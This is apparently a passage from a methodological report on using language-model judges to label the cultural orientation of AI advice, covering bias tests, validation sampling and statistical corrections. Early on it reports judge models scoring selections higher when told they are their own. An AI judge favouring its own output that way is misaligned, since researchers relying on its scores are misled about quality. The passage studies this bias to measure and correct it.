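The audit's judge prompt named the user's country, which could lead the model to apply a stereotype. Models that judge quality provide the clearest evidence that a few words of background can change a score.

In the second part of their study, Chae and colleagues told each judge that a selection was either "your own selection" or that of "another language model", whether or not this was true. All ten judges gave higher scores when told the selection was their own. The average difference was about 0.4 points on the 7-point scale, and it was nearly the same whether or not the judge had actually made the selection.

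Popov's other experiment comes closer to stating a country. Three judges marked four texts that Popov had written, 152 times under each of six filenames, including "Document_from_Chen" and "Document_from_Sergey". The table shows the mark out of 10 with Chen's name minus the mark with Sergey's.

| Judge | Teaching assignment | Book section | Chess article | Exam answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
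| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.07 | −0.08 | −0.01 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.21 | +0.07 | −0.28 | +0.22 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.11 | −0.35 | +0.01 | +0.24 | −0.05 |

The average marks hardly change with the name, but for two of the judges this is because gains on one text offset losses on another. The differences are also larger than they look, since Gemini's marks all lay between 4.2 and 6.8. Popov also varied the filenames in the experiment with 90 texts. There, the filename effect that was consistent across texts accounted for about 63% of the filename-related variance for GPT and Gemini, but only 18% for Claude.

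These results make the audit's comparison of Nigeria and the United States less reassuring, because a label can change the scores of particular texts while barely changing the average. This matters little for the audit's headline average, but it could matter a good deal for its results on single topics, which rest on far fewer replies.

Still, a name in a filename only weakly hints at who the writer is, whereas the audit stated the reader's country, and marking prose is a different task from coding a reason. A country may affect orientation labels more than Chen's name affected marks, because judge models have learned to associate countries with family duty. It may also affect them less, if the codebook requires judges to base the label on words in the reply.

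### Language and translation

In a multilingual study, the judge can read each reply in its original language or in English translation, and either choice can change the labels.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested judge models that choose the better of two texts. The judges performed better in European languages than in African ones, and the difference was larger on culture-related subjects. When the two texts were in different languages, the judges favoured the text in the more widely used language. This may be partly because they favour text that is easier for them to predict, but predictability explained only part of the effect. For orientation labels, the main risk is probably that a judge makes more errors in Hausa than in German. More errors usually shrink measured differences, so Hausa advice from two generators could look more alike than it is.

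Translation puts all the replies into a language the judge handles well, but it loses some cues. A Korean reply may call a man's brother *hyeong*, a word for an older brother, while the English translation says only "your brother". If the reply appeals to the respect due to an elder, the translation has removed part of the evidence for duty.

For *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) took 600 questions about interpersonal problems from an English-language forum and had eight models answer them in 13 languages. For the 12 languages other than English, they compared two methods. In one, the model answered a translated question in the target language, and they had the answer translated into English. In the other, the model was told to respond as a native speaker, for example of Korean, and answered the English question in English. GPT-4o then scored the advice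 from 1 to 5 on directness, formality, emotional expressiveness, concreteness and social attunement (attention to feelings and relationships).

The persona answers scored lower than the translated ones on every quality except directness. On social attunement, the closest of the five qualities to harmony, they scored 0.20 standard deviations lower.

To test whether this depended on the judge, Won and Hu had Claude Sonnet 5 score three of the models' answers to 100 of the questions. The two judges agreed on the direction of 58 of the 60 differences, one for each combination of language and quality, and the sizes of the differences correlated at 0.89. They agreed nearly as well on answers GPT-4o had written, matching in direction on 12 of 13 measures. Self-preference therefore seems to have had little effect on these descriptive scores. This evidence is useful because most research on self-preference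 concerns judgments of how good an answer is.

Agreement on direction is a weak test, however, because a judge that halved every difference would still match the other judge on all 60 directions and correlate perfectly with it. More importantly, both judges read the same English text. The native-language answers had been translated and the persona answers hadn't, so any trace of translation would look like a difference between the two methods, whichever judge was used. Won and Hu repeated their main analysis with only the best-translated questions and got almost the same results, but this didn't test the translation of the answers.

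Another of their results gives some reason to suspect that translation removes cues. The models also had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing and a softer course such as mediation or compromise, a step that needed no judge. Models working in Japanese, Korean or Chinese chose confrontation 23.0% of the time, compared with 34.1% in English. Yet GPT-4o scored the translated advice from these languages 0.46 standard deviations lower on social attunement than the English advice. Both results could be accurate, because a model can choose a gentle course without writing with attention to feelings. But lost cues would produce the same pattern, and a study of harmony would then miss it in the languages where many researchers expect to find it.

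Researchers can measure this loss without correct labels. They can translate a set of English replies into Korean and back, then have the judge code both versions. The generator, the dilemma and the recommendation stay the same, so if the labels change more often than when the judge codes the same text twice, translation must have caused some of the changes.

### Why agreement between judges can't rule out a shared bias

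Suppose two judges score the same reply, with its true orientation T, an error B that they share, and separate noise:

S₁ = T + B + e₁
S₂ = T + B + e₂

The difference between their scores is e₁ − e₂. B cancels, so comparing the two judges cannot reveal it, however many replies they score.

Correlations between judges can't reveal shared errors either. Suppose each judge's scores have a variance of 1, of which 0.2 is independent noise. If the other 0.8 is all true orientation, the judges correlate at 0.80 with each other and at 0.89 with the true orientation. If the 0.8 consists of 0.5 true orientation and 0.3 shared error, such as a habit of scoring long replies as more collectivist, the judges still correlate at 0.80 with each other. Their correlation with the true orientation falls to 0.71, but a researcher can't detect this drop from their scores alone.

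Mistral and Qwen, for example, both underestimated opposition to abortion by 23.6 percentage points. They may have missed different tweets, but a researcher who compared only their totals would have taken the match as confirmation that the estimates were right.

Judge models are likely to share errors, as Jeripity Venkata warns about the audit's two judges. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* likewise notes that language models often share political tendencies, so a panel of them isn't independent. The same limit applies to PLURAL's model-only check.

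Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, because if two judges give a reply different labels and the codebook allows only one, at least one of them is wrong. A second judge can therefore reveal errors, but its agreement doesn't show that the first judge is right.

### Tests that would measure the bias

Three experiments would each isolate a different part of the error.

To test for this bias, a researcher can have the judge code each reply several times, changing only the user's stated country. Since the reply is identical, any systematic difference in the labels comes from the country. Popov's results show that the labels have to be compared reply by reply, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. The researcher could count how many labels change when the country changes and how many change when the judge repeats the same prompt. If 4% of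 labels change on a repeat and 15% change with a new country, the country accounts for roughly 11 percentage points.

The swap should use the audit's own prompt and software, because results can depend on the set-up. In a small side experiment with the exam answer, Popov found that naming Claude as the source raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's mark by 0.69 in the original set-up. Naming Claude made almost no difference when he sent the same text through another program, and it lowered the mark by 0.28 with an uploaded file.

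Whether a changed label is a mistake depends on the codebook, which has to state if coders may consider local custom when they interpret a phrase such as "talk to your parents first". If they must take the words literally, every systematic change is an error.

**Minimal pairs** are replies that differ only in the reason they give, so the researcher knows the correct label from the start. The recommendation should vary separately from the reason, as in this invented set.

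| Correct label | Reply that recommends staying | Reply that recommends leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy-focused | "Stay. You've said this is the life you want." | "Take the job. It's the career you want." |
| Duty-focused | "Stay. You're the eldest, and it's your place to help." | "Take the job. You're the eldest, and you owe them the income." |
| Harmony-focused | "Stay. Leaving now would split the family." | "Take the job. Refusing would start a quarrel with your parents." |
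| No dominant orientation | "Stay." | "Take the job." |

A judge that equates leaving with autonomy will label most ordinary replies correctly but mislabel the duty-focused and harmony-focused replies in the right-hand column. The bottom row measures the judge's default directly. If the judge labels "Take the job" as autonomy-focused, it has added a reason that the text doesn't contain.

Longer versions of the test could add hints of each orientation one at a time and record how many it takes to change the judge's label. A judge that switches to the autonomy label after one hint, but to the duty label only after three, will undercount duty in subtle advice. Constructed replies are less ambiguous than real ones, so a good result shows only that the judge can tell the labels apart when the reason for the advice is plain.

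**Crossing judges with generators.** In this design, every judge codes the advice of every generator, including its own model's. Suppose judge A gives generator A's advice an average of 4.2 and generator B's 3.6, while judge B gives the same two sets 4.0 and 3.7. The gap between the sets is 0.6 under judge A and 0.3 under judge B. A constant shift in either judge's scores can't explain this difference, because it would raise or lower both of that judge's averages equally and leave the gap unchanged.

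The scores alone don't show which judge is wrong. If human coders find a gap of 0.3 on the same replies, judge A is either favouring one set (a pair term) or stretching the scale. To tell which, the researcher can check how judge A scores the differences among generator B's replies alone. Judge A is stretching the scale if it doubles those differences too, and the problem is a pair term if it reproduces them accurately.

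Popov's 90-text experiment used this crossed design but had no human marks, so it measured only how each judge treated its own texts relative to the other models' texts. It could not show whether a judge overrated its own texts or underrated the others', and it could not detect an error shared by all three judges. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used a crossed design with human scores, but those scores were for quality. An orientation study would need the same design with the codebook's labels and human coders from more than one pool.

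## How can a study check and correct its judge?

Researchers can correct a judge's errors if they know how often it makes each kind of error on their study's own replies. To find out, they have people code a random subset of those replies, called the validation sample, using the same codebook as the judge.

### Drawing the validation sample

A simple random draw is easy to analyse but may contain too few replies in a less common language or with a rare label. If the judge labels 15% of replies duty-focused, a draw of 100 will include only about 15 such replies. Researchers can instead group the replies by country, language, generator model and judge's label, then draw a set number at random from each group. They have to record each group's sampling rate for use in the analysis.

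Suppose the judge labels 4,200 of 6,000 replies autonomy-focused, and researchers draw 200 of these and 200 of the other 1,800. Human coders label 167 of the first 200 and 21 of the second 200 autonomy-focused. Each sampled reply stands for 21 replies in the first group and 9 in the second, so the autonomy share is (167 × 21 + 21 × 9) / 6,000, or about 62%. Ignoring the sampling rates would give 188 out of 400, or 47%.

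A study needs a separate pool of coders for each culture it makes claims about, since a judge can match one pool's labels and not another's. The coders shouldn't know which model wrote a reply or how the judge labelled it, because people easily accept a plausible label once they have seen it. Whether the coders should know the user's country depends on the codebook, but they and the judge should have the same information.

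Researchers should test and revise the codebook on a separate set of replies before anyone codes the validation sample. They should also finalize the judge's prompt by then. If they adjust the prompt until the judge does well on the validation sample, its error rates on that sample will be lower than on other replies.

At least three people from each pool should code each reply, because a single coder's mistakes look like mistakes by the judge. Suppose the judge is always right and 80% of replies are autonomy-focused, but a single coder mislabels one reply in ten at random. The coder will find autonomy in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of replies, so correcting the judge to match the coder would change the right figure, 80%, to 74%. Using the majority label from three such coders, whose errors are independent, would give about 78%.

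### Correcting one label

The judge's share of autonomy-focused replies depends on the true share and on two error rates. Sensitivity is the proportion of truly autonomy-focused replies that the judge catches. Specificity is the proportion of other replies from which it correctly withholds the label. Solving the earlier equation for the true share gives

corrected share = (judge's share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

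Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models used as judges.

Suppose the judge labels 70% of replies autonomy-focused. Measured against coder pool A, the judge has 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity, so the corrected share is (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1), or about 62%. Measured against pool B, it has the same sensitivity but 85% specificity, so the corrected share is 0.55 / 0.80, or about 69%.

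Both calculations are right. Pool B's coders accept more of the judge's autonomy labels, so the correction lowers the autonomy estimate less. The formula estimates what a given pool would have found if it had coded every reply, and researchers still have to choose which pool to use as the reference or report both results.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that assigns labels at random. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking J before trusting a corrected result, because a small J magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates. With pool A, where J is 0.65, overestimating specificity by five points changes the answer from 58% to 62%. A judge with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity has a J of only 0.20. If it labelled half the replies autonomy-focused, the corrected share would be 50%, but only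 33% if the specificity were really 55%.

The formula can also give impossible answers. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the corrected share is negative whenever the observed share is lower than the false-positive rate. If the judge gives the autonomy label to 30% of the replies that shouldn't have it, but to only 20% of all replies, the corrected share with pool A's sensitivity is −15%. A negative share means that the error rates don't fit these replies, perhaps because the validation sample was too small or came from a different source.

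This method also cannot correct a judge that almost never uses a label. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that looked for faults in the work of AI agents handling transactions and reported none in one set. The paper concludes that a reported rate near zero gives almost no information about the true rate. Likewise, if an audit's judge never chose "duty-focused", only human coders could find the duty-focused replies among those with other labels.

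### Correcting three labels together

When there are three labels, researchers replace sensitivity and specificity with a confusion matrix, which records how the judge labels replies that the coders consider autonomy-focused, duty-focused or harmony-focused. In this invented example, each column adds up to 100%.

| | Pool A: autonomy | Pool A: duty | Pool A: harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: autonomy | 95% | 15% | 40% |
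| Judge: duty | 2% | 80% | 5% |
| Judge: harmony | 3% | 5% | 55% |

If the judge's shares are 70% autonomy, 15% duty and 15% harmony, the true shares a, d and h have to satisfy

0.95a + 0.15d + 0.40h = 0.70
0.02a + 0.80d + 0.05h = 0.15
0.03a + 0.05d + 0.55h = 0.15

The corrected shares are about 62% autonomy, 16% duty and 22% harmony. The autonomy share matches the result for one label. The matrix also shows that the judge's duty share was nearly right and its harmony share was about a third too low, which accounts for most of the excess autonomy.

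The matrix needs more human coding than a single label does. In a simple random sample of 300 replies, about 67 would be harmony-focused, so the 55% in the bottom corner would have a margin of error of about 12 points. Drawing extra replies from those the judge labelled harmony-focused helps, if the analysis accounts for the different sampling rates. But the harmony-focused replies that the judge missed are under the other labels, so the study needs to sample those groups too.

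### Why each generator and language needs its own error rates

Error rates measured on one generator model's advice may not apply to another's, even if the judge treats every generator alike, because the mix of advice can differ. In the matrix above, the judge gives the autonomy label to 15% of duty-focused replies and 40% of harmony-focused ones, or about 30% of the two groups combined. Suppose another generator's advice is 60% autonomy-focused, 30% duty-focused and 10% harmony-focused. The combined rate falls to about 21%, and a researcher who still used 30% to correct the judge's labels would report an autonomy share of 55% instead of 60%.

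The full matrix solves that problem, but one matrix can't correct the results for two generators if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose the true autonomy shares are 50% for generator A and 45% for generator B. The judge correctly labels 95% of autonomy-focused replies from both, but it also mislabels 25% of A's other replies and 35% of B's as autonomy-focused. It will report 60% for A and 62% for B. Correcting both figures with A's error rates gives 50% for A and 53% for B, so B still appears to give more autonomy-focused advice than A, although it gives less.

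Fiedler found such a reversal with real data. Two judge models marked exam answers from two small generators, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, Mistral Large's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. When the correction used the same error rates for both generators, one comparison in the study gave a confident result in the wrong direction. In his simulations, a large enough difference in J made this shared correction worse than no correction. The study covered exam marking, but the same arithmetic applies to coding advice.

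Researchers have to code some replies from each generator to check whether sharing error rates across generators is defensible, and this takes much of the work that sharing would have saved. Fiedler suggests reporting J for each generator with a confidence interval for the difference, and adds that an interval containing zero doesn't prove that the error rates are the same. With a small sample, the interval will contain zero even when the rates differ a lot.

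The same reasoning applies to languages. Even a careful study can apply error rates to cases on which they weren't tested. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether two peer reviewers had made similar points, and corrected the results using error rates from a set that included no pairs of two human reviewers. The paper applied those rates to such pairs anyway, which it calls a "plausible but untested assumption".

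Estimating a separate error rate for each combination of generator and language is expensive. With three generators, four languages, and 100 replies per combination, a study would have 1,200 replies to label. If three coders from each of two pools labeled every reply, it would need 7,200 human labels. A team that can't afford this would do better to study fewer languages than to use error rates measured on other combinations.

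### Combining many machine labels with few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientific data of many kinds, skips the error rates. It takes the judge's average over the replies that nobody coded and subtracts the judge's average error on those that people did code:

estimate = (1/N) Σ fᵢ − (1/n) Σ (fⱼ − Yⱼ)

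Here f is the judge's label and Y is the human label. Both equal 1 if the reply is autonomy-focused and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers the N replies without human labels, and the second covers the n replies in the validation sample.

Suppose the judge codes 6,300 replies and researchers draw 300 of them at random for pool A. The judge labels 216 of the 300 autonomy-focused (72%) and the coders label 194 (about 65%), so the judge's figure is about 7 points too high. The judge labels 70% of the other 6,000 replies autonomy-focused, and subtracting the 7 points gives a corrected estimate of about 63%.

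The coders' figure of 65% is a little higher by chance. The judge found autonomy more often in the sample than in the remaining replies, which suggests that autonomy was slightly overrepresented in the sample. Prediction-powered inference uses this difference, which an analysis of the human labels alone leaves out.

The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(v₁/n + v₂/N)

where v₁ is the variance of the judge's errors, f − Y, and v₂ is the variance of its labels. When N is large, the margin depends mostly on v₁, so a more accurate judge gives a narrower interval. The table compares the methods in the same example, where the judge wrongly labelled 32 of the 300 replies autonomy-focused and missed 10.

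| Method | Autonomy share | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels alone | 70% | ±1.2 points |
| 300 human labels alone | 65% | ±5.4 points |
| Correction from sensitivity and specificity | 62% | ±6.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 63% | ±4.3 points |

Using the judge's labels alone gives by far the smallest margin of error, but that margin accounts only for sampling error, not for the judge's systematic error. The prediction-powered estimate is about as precise as one from 470 human labels, so the judge saves about 170 human labels, which is useful but far fewer than its 6,000 labels might suggest.

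Correcting with known error rates is less precise here than using the human labels alone. It is useful because researchers can apply those rates to replies that nobody has coded, but this is risky when the generator or language changes, because the error rates may change too.

All these margins treat the replies as independent, so they are too narrow for a study with only ten dilemmas. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handled a similar problem by repeatedly resampling whole papers, with all their reviews, and drawing new error rates for the judge each time. A study of advice could resample whole dilemmas.

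Prediction-powered inference requires the human-coded replies and the uncoded ones to come from the same population, which drawing the validation sample at random from all the replies ensures. A study in four languages, for example, could not use a validation sample of only English replies. The judge must also be independent of the validation sample, which is another reason to finish the judge's prompt before using that sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that under these conditions, poor predictions make estimates less precise but not invalid.

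Using a judge can make the basic estimate less precise than the human labels alone. If the judge and the coders disagreed on a third of replies, equally often in each direction, v₁ would be 0.33, compared with a variance of 0.23 for the human labels. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this loss of precision with a setting, chosen from the data, that moves the estimate towards the human labels when the judge adds little.

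Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, works on the same principle but suits samples with unequal sampling rates. It gives every reply a corrected value:

Ỹ = g + (R/π)(Y − g)

The prediction g is a statistical model's estimate of the human label, based on the judge's label and other details, such as the reply's language. R is 1 if people coded the reply and 0 if they didn't, and π is the probability that the reply entered the sample. The estimated share is the average of all the corrected values.

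When researchers sample one in ten replies from a group for human coding, π is 0.1. If the model predicts 0 for harmony on a sampled reply but the coders label it harmony-focused, its corrected value is 0 + (1/0.1)(1 − 0), or 10. The value exceeds 1 because this reply stands for ten, including nine that have no human labels and keep their predicted 0.

Researchers must know π for every reply, and it must be above zero. If none of a study's coders read Hausa, π would be zero for its Hausa replies, and no formula could make up for that. Egami and colleagues also fit the prediction model on one part of the human labels and apply it to another, so that no reply influences its own prediction.

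In tests of the method with 100 human labels per task, an older language model identified misinformation correctly about 78% of the time, but its estimate of the share of misinformation was off by 9 points. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true share in only 0.6% of trials. With the correction, the intervals contained the true share in 96% of trials, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for human labels alone. For hate speech, where the model was correct only 36% of the time, the correction did hardly better than human labels alone.

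These methods treat the human labels as correct, and Egami and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in those labels carry over into the results. If pools A and B read the advice differently, researchers need to run the analysis once for each pool.

### Can the judge stand in for a coder?

Correcting the estimated share of replies with a given label doesn't correct the label on any particular reply. Researchers who sort replies by label, or pick out duty-focused ones to examine, need to know whether the judge's labels are as good as another person's. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It requires at least three human coders and usually 50 to 100 replies.

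The test leaves out one coder at a time and compares how well the judge and that coder match the remaining coders. Suppose the first two coders label a reply autonomy-focused, the third labels it harmony-focused, and the judge labels it autonomy-focused. When the third coder is left out, the judge matches both remaining coders and the third coder matches neither, so the judge does better. When the first coder is left out, the judge and the first coder each match one of the remaining two, so they tie.

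For each coder, researchers calculate how often the judge did at least as well as the coder and how often the coder did at least as well as the judge, so a tie counts for both. The judge "wins" against that coder if its rate is significantly higher than the coder's rate minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of machine labels. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained coders and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge passes if it wins against at least half the coders after a correction for multiple comparisons.

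The allowance lets a judge pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces. Suppose the judge does at least as well as a trained coder on 82% of replies, and the coder does at least as well as the judge on 90%. The 8-point gap is within the 15-point allowance, but showing this with statistical confidence would take about 150 replies, more than the usual 50 to 100.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of prompt. In the dataset closest to advice, experts rated the emotional support that language models gave to queer young people. All six models passed on sensitivity, but all six failed on four of the ten qualities, which tended to require more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. The models are now outdated, but the uneven results are a good reason to test duty and harmony separately.

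When a panel mixes cultures, a judge can pass without ever reflecting one culture's view. For example, a panel might have two coders from pool A and one from pool B, with a judge that always adopts pool A's reading. When the pools disagree, the judge beats pool B's coder and ties with each of pool A's. If the sample is large enough, the allowance turns those ties into wins, so the judge could pass. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each domain separately, and the same approach would work for coder pools.

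Weak coders also make the test easier to pass, so researchers should report how well the coders agreed. A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (2026), doesn't require the same people to code every reply, so it would suit a study with coders in several countries. It replaces one human label with the judge's and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. Models passed in about half of its experiments on real data.

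### When the choice of judge decides the result

A study can reach the wrong conclusion even when its judge passes a test of its labels. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens when researchers use model labels to compare groups of texts. They repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts per task, then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos are more right-wing on economics than Labour ones. An audit that tests whether one generator gives more autonomy-focused advice than another makes the same kind of comparison.

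For each hypothesis, one study compared the conclusion from a model's labels with the conclusion from human labels. Its measure of risk gives equal weight to false discoveries and to real differences that the model's labels hid or reversed. The risk was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, compared with 53% for purely random labels.

Baumann and colleagues found that even an accurate model can lead to wrong conclusions. In one task, a model with an F1 of 0.93 did so half the time. This can happen when a model's few errors are concentrated in one of the groups being compared, as when a judge misreads one generator more than another. The study also found that passing the alternative annotator test did not guarantee sound conclusions, and that agreement between human coders did not predict the risk of wrong ones.

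A dishonest researcher can often get the result they want by choosing the model and prompt. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one in 94% of cases. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98% of cases and reversed it in 68%. Limiting the choice to the seven best models still allowed false discoveries in about 70% of cases.

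An honest researcher can make the same mistake by trying several judges and keeping the one whose result looks most sensible. If there is no true difference in a comparison and each of 20 combinations has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The real figure is lowered by the fact that labels from different prompts aren't independent, but raised by the study's individual error rates, which were far above 5%.

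A conclusion counted as wrong even if the result was just significant with the human labels and just missed significance with the model's, and the risk of a wrong conclusion was highest near that threshold. Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates changed little when they allowed for uncertainty in the human result. They also removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, so the risk could be higher for advice, where such texts are common. All 18 models are now old, so the exact percentages may not hold for current judges.

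Their findings on corrections are less encouraging than those of Egami and colleagues. Corrections such as design-based supervised learning reduced false discoveries, but they missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels. On average, 1,000 human labels with no model labels gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

The two studies mostly measured different things. Egami and colleagues measured how close an estimate came to the true value, and their gains over human labels alone were often small. Baumann and colleagues counted yes-or-no verdicts on significance, where a valid but wide interval often means a missed difference. For an audit that reports shares with margins of error, the correction still seems worthwhile if the judge is accurate; otherwise, the researchers might as well report the human sample.

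### What to report

The report should print the judge's full prompt, including the codebook, any examples, the information about the user and the rule for turning the output into a label. It should also give the judge model's exact version, its settings and the dates of the runs, and list every judge and prompt the researchers tried. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing judges and prompts in advance and registering the plan publicly, so that researchers aren't tempted to pick a favourite afterwards.

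Readers need to know who the human coders were, how the researchers trained them and drew the sample, and what the sampling rates were. The study should report agreement within each coder pool and between each pool and the judge, with a confusion matrix for each generator and language. The matrices should give counts as well as percentages, so that readers can see when a figure such as 75% rests on only 8 cases. Publishing the individual human and machine labels would let others repeat the correction with a different method.

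Finally, the main result should appear under several judges, with and without correction. The autonomy shares below are invented.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 70% | 57% | 76% |
| Corrected to pool A | 62% | 61% | 64% |
| Corrected to pool B | 69% | 68% | 71% |

The uncorrected figures differ by up to 19 points, and a study with only one judge could have reported any of them. Within each corrected row, the three judges' figures nearly match because they all estimate what the same coder pool would have said. If they had stayed far apart, the likely causes would be a validation sample that was too small or error rates measured on the wrong replies. Changing or adding judges would not remove the 7-point difference between the coder pools.
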